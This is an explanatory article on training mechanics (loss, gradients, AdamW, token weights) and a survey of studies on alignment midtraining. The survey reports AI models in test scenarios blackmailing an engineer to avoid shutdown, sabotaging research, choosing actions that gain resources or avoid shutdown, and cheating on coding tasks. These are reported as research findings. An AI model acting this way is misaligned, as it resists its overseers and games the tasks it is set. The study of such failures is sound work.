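# How the pre-training loop is reused for alignment: data, loss and number of steps

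## What happens in one training step, and which parts can be changed?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text before it. Developers train one in stages. In pre-training, by far the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next word in trillions of words from web pages, academic papers and code. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training covers all later training and turns the base model into an assistant. Alignment here means getting a model to follow instructions and act on the values its developers intend. Most alignment training happens in post-training.

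Alignment and pre-training are mechanically nearly the same. In each step, the network predicts text, and the training program measures the error, works out how each adjustable number in the network contributed to it, and changes those numbers slightly. Developers steer this process by choosing the text, how much each piece of it counts, and the number and size of the changes.

Few developers publish all of these choices, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) did for Olmo 3, a family of models in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion adjustable numbers. Ai2 released the data, the code and saved copies of the network for every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). It published a newer suite of five smaller models, Olmicro, in November 2026, but Olmo 3 is a good example to follow because its documentation covers the whole process from raw web text to reinforcement learning.

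### From text to probabilities

A network computes with numbers, so a program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then replaces each token with its position in a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one is split into several. Olmo 3 uses the same tokeniser as its predecessor, OLMo 2. Ai2 derived this tokeniser, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 entries, from one of OpenAI's.

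The forward pass is the computation that leads from tokens to predictions. The network looks up a list of numbers for each token (5,120 of them in the 32-billion version of Olmo 3) and passes these lists through a stack of layers, 64 in this case. Inside each layer a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, never the reverse. What comes out at the top is one list per position, the hidden state. An output layer then multiplies the hidden state by a table with one row for each vocabulary entry. The result is a score for every possible next token, called a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

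$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The network makes such a prediction at every position at once. Olmo 3's pre-training used sequences of 8,192 tokens, so a single sequence supplies about 8,000 predictions. The right answer to each one is the next token in the document, so nobody has to label the data. In code, the list of right answers is the input shifted by one position. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, part of a widely used open-source training library, uses the same shift in post-training. At each position the network receives the real preceding tokens, even where its own predictions would have been wrong.

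### Measuring the error: a worked example

Training needs one number that goes down as predictions get better, and that number is the cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy compares two probability distributions, but the document contains only one actual next token, so the target distribution puts all its probability there. The formula then simplifies to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) sets out. The loss is zero if the network is certain of the correct token and about 11.5 if it spreads the probability evenly over 100,000 tokens, which is roughly where an untrained network starts.

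Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "blue", "grey" and "green", and a document begins "The sky is". The network gives these tokens the logits 2, 1 and 0, and softmax then gives "grey" a probability of 0.245. The document continues with "grey", so the loss is −ln 0.245, or 1.41.

The next step is to compute the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each logit changes. For softmax with cross-entropy, the loss is $\log \sum_u e^{z_u}$ minus the logit of the correct token. Differentiating the first term gives the softmax probabilities, and differentiating the second subtracts 1 at the correct token. The gradient is therefore the predicted probabilities minus the target, a result that *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) derives in the same way. In the example, the gradient is (0.665, −0.755, 0.090).

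To lower the loss, one moves against the gradient. Subtracting it once, at full size, from the logits gives the following:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Gradient | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 1.335 | 0.362 |
| grey (correct) | 1 | 0.245 | −0.755 | 1.755 | 0.551 |
| green | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | −0.090 | 0.087 |

The probability of the correct token rises from 0.245 to about 0.55, and the loss falls from 1.41 to 0.60. The loss has no term for "blue" or "green". Their probabilities fall only because all the probabilities must sum to 1, so raising one token's probability lowers those of its competitors. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) makes this point about pre-training in general. "Blue" accounts for nearly all of the decrease because it held most of the probability assigned to incorrect tokens.

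### From the error to new weights

Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of stored numbers that the forward pass multiplies and adds. It cannot adjust the logits directly, because the network computes them afresh for each text. Backpropagation finds the gradient for each weight by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output.

Each output-layer weight connects one number in the hidden state to one token in the vocabulary, and its gradient is that number times the error on the token's logit. If the number is 0.5 and the error on the "grey" logit is −0.755, the gradient of the weight connecting them is −0.755 × 0.5, or about −0.38. The gradient of the hidden state is the sum of all the tokens' output-layer rows, each multiplied by that token's error. *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) gives both formulas. The hidden state's gradient becomes the error signal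 for the layer below, and each layer passes its own signal down to the next until the bottom of the stack.

An optimiser then turns gradients into changes. The simplest would subtract a small multiple of each gradient from its weight. Language models mostly use a more elaborate rule, AdamW, which *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, describes as the standard point of reference for the field:

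$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t \;-\; \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is a weight and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales how far the weights move. $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, which smooths out noise from one step to the next. $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares, and dividing by its square root evens out the differences between weights that usually have large gradients and those that usually have small ones. $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The factor $(1-\eta\lambda)$ applies weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

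The "W" in AdamW refers to its separate handling of weight decay. In the older method, Adam, programmers usually added weight decay to the gradient, where the division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ distorted it. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) took it out of the gradient and got better results on image classification. AdamW needs extra memory to store two running averages for each weight, which adds 64 billion numbers for the larger Olmo 3.

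On AdamW's first step, the two averages are simply the gradient and its square, so each weight moves up or down by almost exactly the learning rate, however large or small its gradient. More generally, if the entire loss is multiplied by ten, the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the update and cancels. The loss therefore matters through how heavily it treats some tokens relative to others, while the learning rate sets the overall size of a change.

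### Batch, step, epoch and learning rate

A single sentence is a poor guide to how billions of weights should change, so training averages the gradients over a batch, a set of sequences that the network processes together, and then updates the weights once. Each such update is called a step. Many of the individual gradients point in opposite directions and partly cancel, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* calls what remains "the net vote across the batch".

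For the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a pre-training batch held 1,024 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 8.4 million tokens. Pre-training covered 5.5 trillion tokens, so it took roughly 656,000 steps. The learning rate rose from zero to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 steps, then fell along a cosine curve to about a tenth of its peak. Large updates help early on, when improvements are easy to find, and smaller ones later let the network's weights settle.

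An epoch is one full pass through a training dataset. Olmo 3's pre-training mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model stopped at about 93% of one epoch. The model could still be trained on the same document more than once, because the mix itself contains repeats. When Ettinger and colleagues assembled the web portion, they removed the bottom 40% of pages by quality in each topic and included the best pages up to seven times.

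Post-training datasets are far smaller, and the arithmetic is easier to check. One experiment trained OLMo 2 1B, an earlier Ai2 model with about a billion weights, on 861,812 example conversations for two epochs, in batches of 128. Doubling 861,812 and dividing by 128 gives 13,466 steps, rounded up, which is the number *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports for that run.

### What a developer can change

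So far every token has counted equally. Dropping that assumption gives a loss general enough to describe the later stages:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} w_{i,t}\,\log p_\theta(x_{i,t}\mid x_{i,<t})$$

The sums run over the sequences $i$ in the batch and the positions $t$ in each sequence. The token at that position is $x_{i,t}$, everything before it is $x_{i,<t}$, and $T$ is the number of tokens the loss averages over. The new symbol is the token weight $w_{i,t}$, a number that the developer attaches to a piece of training text. It is unrelated to the weights inside the network.

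*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system built around this formula. The system stores every example, whatever the stage, as a sequence of tokens with a weight for each token, and one trainer handles them all.

The formula leaves three things open while the cycle itself stays fixed.

The text is the most obvious part to change. If the model trains on mathematics problems instead of web pages, or on conversations in which an assistant answers politely, the same arithmetic makes different continuations likely.

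The token weight can also be changed. A weight of 1 leaves the worked example unchanged. With a weight of 0, "grey" contributes no error and the network does not learn to produce it, but the word remains in the text and still affects later predictions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example conversations, usually gives the user's messages a weight of 0. Zero weights are also used before post-training. In OLMo 2's midtraining, Ai2's code gives zero weight to any chunk of text in which a short run of tokens repeats 32 or more times in a row.

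A negative weight reverses the direction of the update. With a weight of −1 in the example, the same full-size update lowers the probability of "grey" from 0.245 to 0.076, while "blue" rises from 0.665 to 0.858 and "green" falls from 0.090 to 0.065. A negative weight makes a token less likely without specifying a replacement, so the probability goes to whatever the network already favoured. An ordinary loss reaches its minimum of zero when the correct token is certain, but a negatively weighted loss keeps falling without limit as the unwanted token's probability approaches zero. Methods that use negative weights therefore need some way to limit this.

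Finally, the developer chooses the number of steps and the learning rate. The experiment on OLMo 2 1B took one model from the end of pre-training through every later stage, closely following Ai2's published recipe and using AdamW throughout. The highest learning rate fell by a factor of about 150 across these stages, from about 0.000074 in midtraining (a shorter continuation of pre-training on selected documents) to 0.00003 in SFT, 0.0000025 in preference training and 0.0000005 in reinforcement learning. The table compares the stages and gives the number of updates in each for the same model.

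| Stage | Text | Token weight | Updates, OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | General documents: web pages, papers, code | 1 on every token | 1,907,359 |
| Midtraining | A smaller, curated set, richer in mathematics, code and questions with answers | 1 on nearly every token | 23,852 |
| SFT | Example conversations | 1 on the response, 0 on the prompt | 13,466 |
| Preference training | Two responses to one prompt, one marked as better | Positive on the better response, negative on the worse | 2,905 |
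| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Responses that the model writes during training | Depends on the score of the response; can be positive, zero or negative | 10,416 |

The figure for RL combines two runs of 2,604 rounds, with two updates in each round. Olmo 3 also has a stage before post-training that trains on very long documents, using the same loss as pre-training.

AdamW moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each update, so the number of updates times the average learning rate gives a rough upper limit on how far any weight can move in a stage. For OLMo 2 1B, this limit is about 0.9 in midtraining, 0.2 in SFT, 0.004 in preference training and 0.005 in RL. The last two stages can therefore move the weights far less, but a small movement in the right direction can still change behaviour a good deal.

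### How far the shared formula reaches

Pre-training, midtraining and SFT use exactly the same loss, with different text and token weights. They can also share code. Ettinger and colleagues ran Olmo 3's SFT on OLMo-core, which they had written for pre-training, with smaller batches, a different way of packing text into sequences, and masking. SFT ran eight times faster on OLMo-core than on their separate post-training code, and Ai2's *Supervised finetuning (SFT)* documentation now recommends it to other users. The team kept preference training and RL on the separate code.

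The formula holds in a looser sense for preference training and RL. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Olmo 3 uses for preference training, the token weights depend on how strongly the model already separates the better response from the worse. In RL, they depend on the scores of newly generated responses. The trainer computes the weights, holds them fixed for one update, and then computes new ones. The formula therefore describes each step correctly, but unlike pre-training on a fixed corpus, the run as a whole does not descend towards one fixed target.

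Several groups have nonetheless expressed different post-training methods in a common mathematical form. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) writes the update of any post-training method as the gradient of each token's log-probability times a coefficient, and credits the idea to earlier work by Shao and colleagues. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) derives a similar expression from the goal of earning reward while staying close to a set of demonstrations. Clipping, which is commonly used in RL to ignore updates that would go too far, fits in as a mask that multiplies the coefficient by zero. The paper concludes that SFT and RL can share one loss "without intrinsic conflict". This conclusion concerns only the mathematics, and two data sources that share a loss can still push the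 same model weights in different directions.

Song and colleagues go furthest in treating RL as ordinary likelihood training on the model's own successes. The model writes several answers to a problem. Each correct answer gets a weight of 1 divided by the fraction of answers that were correct, and each wrong answer gets zero. If two answers in eight are right, each of the two gets a weight of 4. Because no weight is negative, they can call the method maximum likelihood, which means fitting a model by making the observed data as probable as possible.

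Most RL in use does make bad answers less likely. The OLMo 2 1B run, for instance, scored each response relative to the others for the same prompt, so below-average responses received negative weights. In *Q&A 3*, the notes for his course on post-training, Lambert, one of Olmo 3's developers, accepts that the losses share a core term and that SFT is the special case in which every weight is positive. He still considers the negative weights a major difference, because they let a model learn from its own mistakes, which SFT cannot do. The worked example supports him to the extent that a weight of −1 affects "blue", "grey" and "green" in a way that a weight of zero on "grey" does not.

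Some recipes include small terms that the formula omits. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 add a penalty called z-loss, which keeps the softmax denominator from becoming extremely large or small. Olmo 3 multiplies this penalty by 0.00001. The penalty helps keep training numerically stable but doesn't teach the model anything about text.

### Alignment is only part of post-training

Post-training covers more than alignment, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Oyallon's *Lecture 5*, from a course on training large models, lists the purposes of post-training as following instructions, matching preferences, being safer, and performing well on targeted tasks. The last is about ability, and it takes up much of the post-training effort in current models.

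Ettinger and colleagues list 13 sources of SFT data for Olmo 3's reasoning models, with about 2.8 million examples in total after filtering. Two of the sources, one of reasoning problems and one of coding problems, account for about 2 million. Three datasets concerned with refusals and with attempts to trick a model into harmful answers account for about 90,000, or 3%. These counts describe the pool and not necessarily the final mix, and a small dataset can have a large effect on behaviour. Still, the name of the stage alone gives a misleading idea of what most of its text is for.

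Midtraining also overlaps with post-training. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked-out reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. Lambert now regards midtraining and SFT as almost indistinguishable in some respects, since both introduce the reasoning behaviour that RL later strengthens.

Song and colleagues removed the boundaries between training stages in a controlled experiment with a model of 124 million weights. They mixed midtraining text into the last part of pre-training and kept it in the mix throughout RL. Accuracy on reasoning puzzles was higher than with separate stages for the same total computation. Results from such a small model on artificial puzzles are weak evidence about systems hundreds of times larger. The experiment does show that the order of the stages is a choice about data, since conventional training is the case in which all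 the text comes from one source at a time.

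## What can a change of data teach when the loss stays the same?

Midtraining keeps the pre-training loss, which weights nearly every token equally, and changes little except the training text. Developers mostly use it to raise scores on capability benchmarks. More recently, several groups have used it for alignment by adding articles, stories and memos about how an AI behaves or should behave. Researchers disagree about whether training on these documents changes what a model does, and about how long any change lasts.

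### How a midtraining run works

A midtraining run starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network's weights, usually taken at or near the end of pre-training. Those weights contain everything the model has learned so far, so the run continues pre-training instead of starting again.

Pre-training usually ends with the learning rate close to its lowest value, where new documents would hardly change the weights. Some developers therefore raise the rate again and let it fall a second time. Others keep it high through most of pre-training and lower it while training on the curated text. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes this second approach for Index-1.9B, a model with 1.9 billion weights. Its developers held the rate at 0.0005, then lowered it to 0.000005 over 400 billion tokens while raising the share of curated data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes the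 same practice more widely, with the best data arriving when the rate falls fastest. One advantage is that few later updates can undo what the model learns from that data. But nobody has established the best pairing of data and learning rate, as *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) points out about Qwen3, a model family whose developers changed both at once.

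The developer then mixes the curated documents with ordinary text, often text from pre-training. This practice, called replay, helps to stop the model from forgetting what it knew. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the tokens comes from curated documents, the loss is, on average,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{curated}}(\theta)$$

Both terms are the usual next-token loss. Doubling the number of curated tokens has about the same effect on the gradient as giving each one a weight of 2, except that new documents also add variety. In the alignment experiments below, $\alpha$ ranges from about 0.01 to 1, and 0.5 is common.

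From here the run repeats the pre-training cycle. Nothing marks the curated documents as instructions, so the run processes a memo about an AI that reported its own mistake the same way it processes a recipe.

Developers choose the documents with the later stages in mind. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) measures how well a midtraining mix fits the later SFT data by comparing how often each token occurs in the two, and checks whether the mix is closer to the SFT data than ordinary web text is. Documents about AI conduct are less directly connected to the later stages, since they often look nothing like the conversations used there.

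### Why a description could change behaviour

A base model asked to play an AI assistant continues a text in which an AI acts. Its training data includes many such texts, including science fiction about machines that turn on their makers and research papers about models that deceive. If most AIs in the training data scheme when someone threatens to switch them off, then scheming is a likely continuation. Training on documents in which AIs accept the shutdown makes scheming less likely, through the same calculation that made "grey" more likely after "The sky is".

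This argument has a gap because the documents mostly describe AIs in the third person, while the model has to act in the first. To act on those descriptions, the model must apply a fact from its training that isn't in the prompt, which *Tell, don't show* (2023) calls out-of-context reasoning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts the standard demonstration, by Berglund and colleagues in 2023. They trained a model on text describing a fictional chatbot called Pangolin that speaks German, and the model then answered in German when prompted as Pangolin.

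Descriptions can also change how a model responds to later examples. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about three invented chatbots, with no samples of their dialogue. One chatbot, Axolotl, was described as using only words that begin with a vowel. The researchers then fine-tuned the model in stages on answers with more and more such words, never mentioning Axolotl. The model picked up this style more readily than a copy that had not seen the descriptions. However, it did not reliably connect a chatbot's style with its name. When the researchers put sample answers in the prompt and asked the model for its name, GPT-4o could recognise itself as Pangolin, another of the chatbots, but samples of Axolotl's style made it less likely to answer "Axolotl" than no samples at all.

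Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found signs of the same process in a full-sized assistant in *Teaching Claude Why*. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where it could sabotage research, and it misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think safety training had tied good behavior to the Claude character, and that outside that character the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave.

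Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the document format matters by rewriting the same material about Claude as chat. Models trained on the documents recalled the facts better and invented fewer than models trained on the chats, though the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. They suspect that models get used to taking in facts from documents during pre-training, whereas training on chats in which the assistant suddenly asserts unfamiliar things may teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

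### Removing bad text or adding good text

The idea of aligning a model before fine-tuning is older than the current interest in midtraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained networks of 124 million weights from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. Each sentence or line of code had an automatic score for offensive language, leaked personal information or badly formatted code, depending on the task.

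They compared several ways of using the scores, most of which changed the loss. Filtering gave low-scoring documents a weight of zero, another method multiplied each segment's loss by an exponential function of its score, and a third lowered the probability of tokens in bad segments. Conditional training, which worked best overall, kept the usual loss and changed the text. Every segment was given a "good" or "bad" marker at the start, and the model trained on all of them. Generation then began with the "good" marker, so the model could learn from bad text without reproducing it. The average toxicity score of its output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also worked well, but it reduced general ability more than conditional training did on two of the three tasks.

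Starting conditional training earlier also helped. When Korbak and colleagues used it throughout, their model scored 0.0013 on personal information (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 when they used it only for the second half of the data and 0.0023 when they used it only for the last tenth. Fine-tuning usually uses an even smaller share than a tenth. The models were tiny, though, and prompts designed to provoke bad output kept getting more effective over ten rounds of attack.

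Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in *Alignment Pretraining*, using larger models and focusing on how AIs behave. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens in pre-training and 50 billion in midtraining. The first was trained on ordinary data. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most text about AI, which cut about 9% of the pre-training data. The other two were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's, and the text explained why.

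The test had 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned but useful for gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Of these questions, 2,671 were drawn from articles and podcasts. Other language models had written the synthetic documents about situations similar to those in these questions, nearly 2,800 per question in each direction. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

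| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents on misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents on aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI reduced misaligned answers, so ordinary web text seems to push models towards them. Adding good examples reduced them much more. Tice and colleagues point out that their positive documents often show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, while filtered data rarely includes the dilemma. This fits the earlier result that a model can benefit from bad text if it also gets a signal about how to regard that text.

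The test is multiple-choice, so it measures which action the model predicts for an AI assistant, not what the model would do over a long task with real tools. The midtraining mix also contained a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to make the format familiar. The textbook questions rule out simple memorisation of the answers, but they still pose the same kind of dilemma in the same form.

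Timing mattered less than in the 2023 experiments. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the positive documents only in midtraining, or only in one billion extra tokens at the end, half of them replayed from earlier data. Late insertion had the larger effect in the base models. After post-training, the model that received the documents only at the end made misaligned choices about 2 percentage points more often than the one that received them throughout, but it was trained on roughly a tenth as much synthetic text. A developer could therefore try adding such documents to an existing base model through further training.

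Ability scores dropped somewhat. After post-training, the average over seven benchmarks was 49% for the ordinary model, 45% with positive documents throughout and 47% with late insertion. Some individual drops were larger, such as the fall from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning with documents throughout. Tice and colleagues ran each condition only once, so part of these differences may be chance.

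### Does the effect survive post-training?

A shift in a base model matters little if post-training erases it. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs, largely following Olmo 3. After this training, when the prompt began with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on positive documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

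After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary model, though not as well as the model trained on positive documents. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training on documents about the subject, whether or not they are positive.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, found the same pattern with a stronger model. The researchers started with three copies of a pre-trained model the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on Tice and colleagues' positive documents and another on the negative ones, using about 340 million tokens and no replay. The third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning, without safety training.

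On the multiple-choice questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In realistic conversations, the positive and negative documents mostly had similar effects, and the models trained on either kind did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tasks where the model acts with tools, such as coding problems that it can pass only by cheating, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment failures more salient to the model, regardless of how the stories ended.

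In 2025, Claude models in a fictional scenario sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. To fix this, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained base models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and act. They then gave the models a short round of ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many were about difficult everyday conversations.

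They then tested whether the effect would last through RL. They took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on constitution documents, and ran RL on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. All four versions improved, and the three trained on documents kept their advantage. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. However, their RL rewarded the same conduct that the documents described, so it tested whether the effect lasts under favourable conditions.

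### When the later examples fit two motives

Fine-tuning examples often show a behaviour without showing the reason for it. An assistant that always recommends the cheaper product may care about the customer's budget or dislike a particular brand, and the two motives lead to different choices in other situations. Midtraining could teach the model, before fine-tuning, which motive explains the examples.

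Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using documents that explain a specification, a written account of how the model should behave and why. In a toy version, some documents linked a liking for cream cheese to affordability, and others linked it to America. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to prefer cream cheese and checked which broader value it also learned. In a more serious version, they trained Qwen models with 32 billion weights on documents about an alignment specification, then on about 10,000 examples of good conduct with written reasoning. They again tested the model in situations where it could take harmful actions such as blackmail.

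Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, cite the original misalignment rates and measured the released models again:

| Model and training | Rate reported by Li and colleagues | Rate measured again |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, original | 68% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5, good examples only | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, documents, then examples | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen3, original | 54% | 51% |
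| Qwen3, good examples only | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen3, documents, then examples | 7% | 11% |

The result holds, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. On Qwen2.5, the documents account for most of the improvement. On Qwen3, the examples alone nearly solve the problem, so the measured benefit of adding the documents is only about 3 points.

The cream cheese experiment held up less well. Baines and colleagues approximately reproduced it on six models and asked whether documents and fine-tuning together did more than the sum of their separate effects. If $T$ is the strength of the wider value, the test is whether

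$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{fine-tuning only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}} > 0$$

A positive result means that the documents changed what the model learned from the examples, rather than only teaching it an opinion directly. Of the twelve comparisons, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect.

For their main experiments, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading crews to voyages. The dispatcher can either follow a charter, which ranks crews by fairness rules such as who has had the fewest voyages this year, or pick the cheapest crew. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents favouring one method or the other, mixed with an equal amount of replay. They midtrained a control model only on unrelated text. After general instruction training,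 they fine-tuned every model on 8,192 assignments where both methods select the same crew, then tested it on assignments where the methods select different crews.

In some runs, the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases where the rules disagreed and the example followed the rule the documents had not taught.

| Midtraining | Fine-tuning examples | Follows charter | Picks cheapest |
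|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | All fit both rules | 37% | 55% |
| Charter | All fit both rules | 90% | 7% |
| Lowest cost | All fit both rules | 5% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 2% favour lowest cost | 5% | 92% |
| Charter | 2% favour lowest cost | 13% | 82% |
| Unrelated text | 2% favour the charter | 77% | 9% |
| Lowest cost | 2% favour the charter | 38% | 46% |

When the examples were all ambiguous, the documents determined the outcome. But 164 contrary examples reduced charter-following from 90% to 13%, only 8 points above the control. More midtraining barely helped. With a billion tokens, charter-following still fell from 89% to 17%.

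The results in the bottom two rows are more encouraging. Baines and colleagues write that contrary examples reverse the preference in either direction, but after fine-tuning on such examples, the model midtrained on lowest cost still picked the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's choice. It followed the charter half as often as the control did after the same fine-tuning. The control preferred the cheaper crew to begin with, so the effect of midtraining withstood contrary examples better when it reinforced a preference the model already had.

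The contrary examples also matter more than their 2% share suggests. The other 8,028 examples fit both rules, so only these 164 show which rule to follow. They also produce much larger gradients, because the error on a token is the gap between the predicted probability and the target. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 in the ambiguous examples and 0.1 in the contrary ones. The ambiguous examples would then contribute a total error of about 80 (8,028 × 0.01), and the contrary ones about 148 (164 × 0.9), which is about 65% of the combined error.

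Replacing SFT with RL weakened the documents' influence even without contrary examples. Baines and colleagues tested this on a Gemma model with 26 billion weights, midtraining its base version and adding the resulting change in weights to the public, instruction-trained version. They report that after SFT on ambiguous cases, charter midtraining raised charter-following by 34 points over the control, although their full results table shows a gap of 20. After RL without written reasoning, the gap was 8 points, and both models preferred the cheapest crew. When allowed to reason in writing, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew.

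### Rules that no example demonstrates

Post-training cannot cover every situation, so much of the hope for midtraining is that it will shape behaviour that the fine-tuning examples don't demonstrate. Seven of the charter's clauses can decide which crew gets a voyage. Baines and colleagues described all seven in the documents but fine-tuned on cases decided by only five of them, this time with every example following the charter. On those five, the control did as well as the midtrained model, so fine-tuning alone was enough. On the other two, midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53%, but raised the score of a smaller model, with 27 billion weights, only from 26% to 37%.

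These figures somewhat overstate the effect of describing the charter, because about half of the documents contained worked examples of a dispatcher applying a rule. In a separate test on a model with 12 billion weights, fine-tuned on ambiguous cases, the full set of documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%. Documents that only described the charter raised it to 37%, so much of the effect came from the worked examples.

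The researchers repeated the exercise with "Python 4", an invented version of the programming language with eight unusual rules. They demonstrated four of the rules in fine-tuning. As training went on, the models used those four more and the other four less. In a later run with RL and written reasoning, use of the undemonstrated rules rose but levelled off at around 20%, while use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%.

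The drop in blackmail that Kutasov and colleagues report, from 65% to 19%, also came without direct demonstrations of the behaviour in training. But the tasks differ. To apply a tie-break rule about quarterly deferrals, a model has to recall a precise, arbitrary fact and use it correctly. Refusing to blackmail an engineer requires no new rule, because the model already knows what blackmail is and that people condemn it. Training on documents may be better at making a familiar kind of character more likely than at teaching unfamiliar procedures.

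### Why the studies disagree

The results disagree partly because some tests were more similar to the training documents than others. Tice and colleagues tested dilemmas much like those in their documents. OpenAI used the same documents and found that the effect faded as its tests became less similar to them. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic reduced blackmail by training a model on stories that were not about blackmail.

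The content of the documents probably matters as well. Tice and colleagues wrote about AIs in general, while Kutasov and colleagues wrote about Claude by name, described its character at length and included the reasons behind each decision in their stories. Their SFT experiments suggest that the reasons account for much of the benefit. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave, in situations much like the test, reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also reasoned about ethics reduced it to about 3%. No study has yet tested both kinds of document with the same model and post-training, so the comparison remains indirect.

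Differences in measurement also make the results harder to interpret. Among Anthropic's experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests that knowledge and conduct improve together. But in the dispatcher experiments, the model trained with 164 contrary examples explained and endorsed the charter about as well as the model trained without them, then ignored it when assigning crews. Interviews alone would have revealed little difference between the two models.

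Results also vary with model size and settings, and nobody has explained why. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) revived the idea of marking bad text. They added a new token to a model's vocabulary and midtrained the model on documents saying that AIs misbehave only where this token appears. The mix had 600 million tokens, half of them replay. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice with the token in the prompt, and tested it without the token. On a model with 120 billion weights, misaligned responses on topics other than those of the advice fell from 41% to 17%. The method did not work reliably on models of 30 and 550 billion weights from the same family. It also did not beat the much simpler method of skipping the documents and stating in the fine-tuning prompt that the assistant gives harmful advice.

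The studies differ most in what the later training rewarded. At Anthropic it reinforced what the documents taught, and the effects added up. At OpenAI it mostly neither reinforced nor opposed what the documents taught, and their effects faded. In the dispatcher experiments a small part of the later training opposed what the documents taught and usually overrode their effects.

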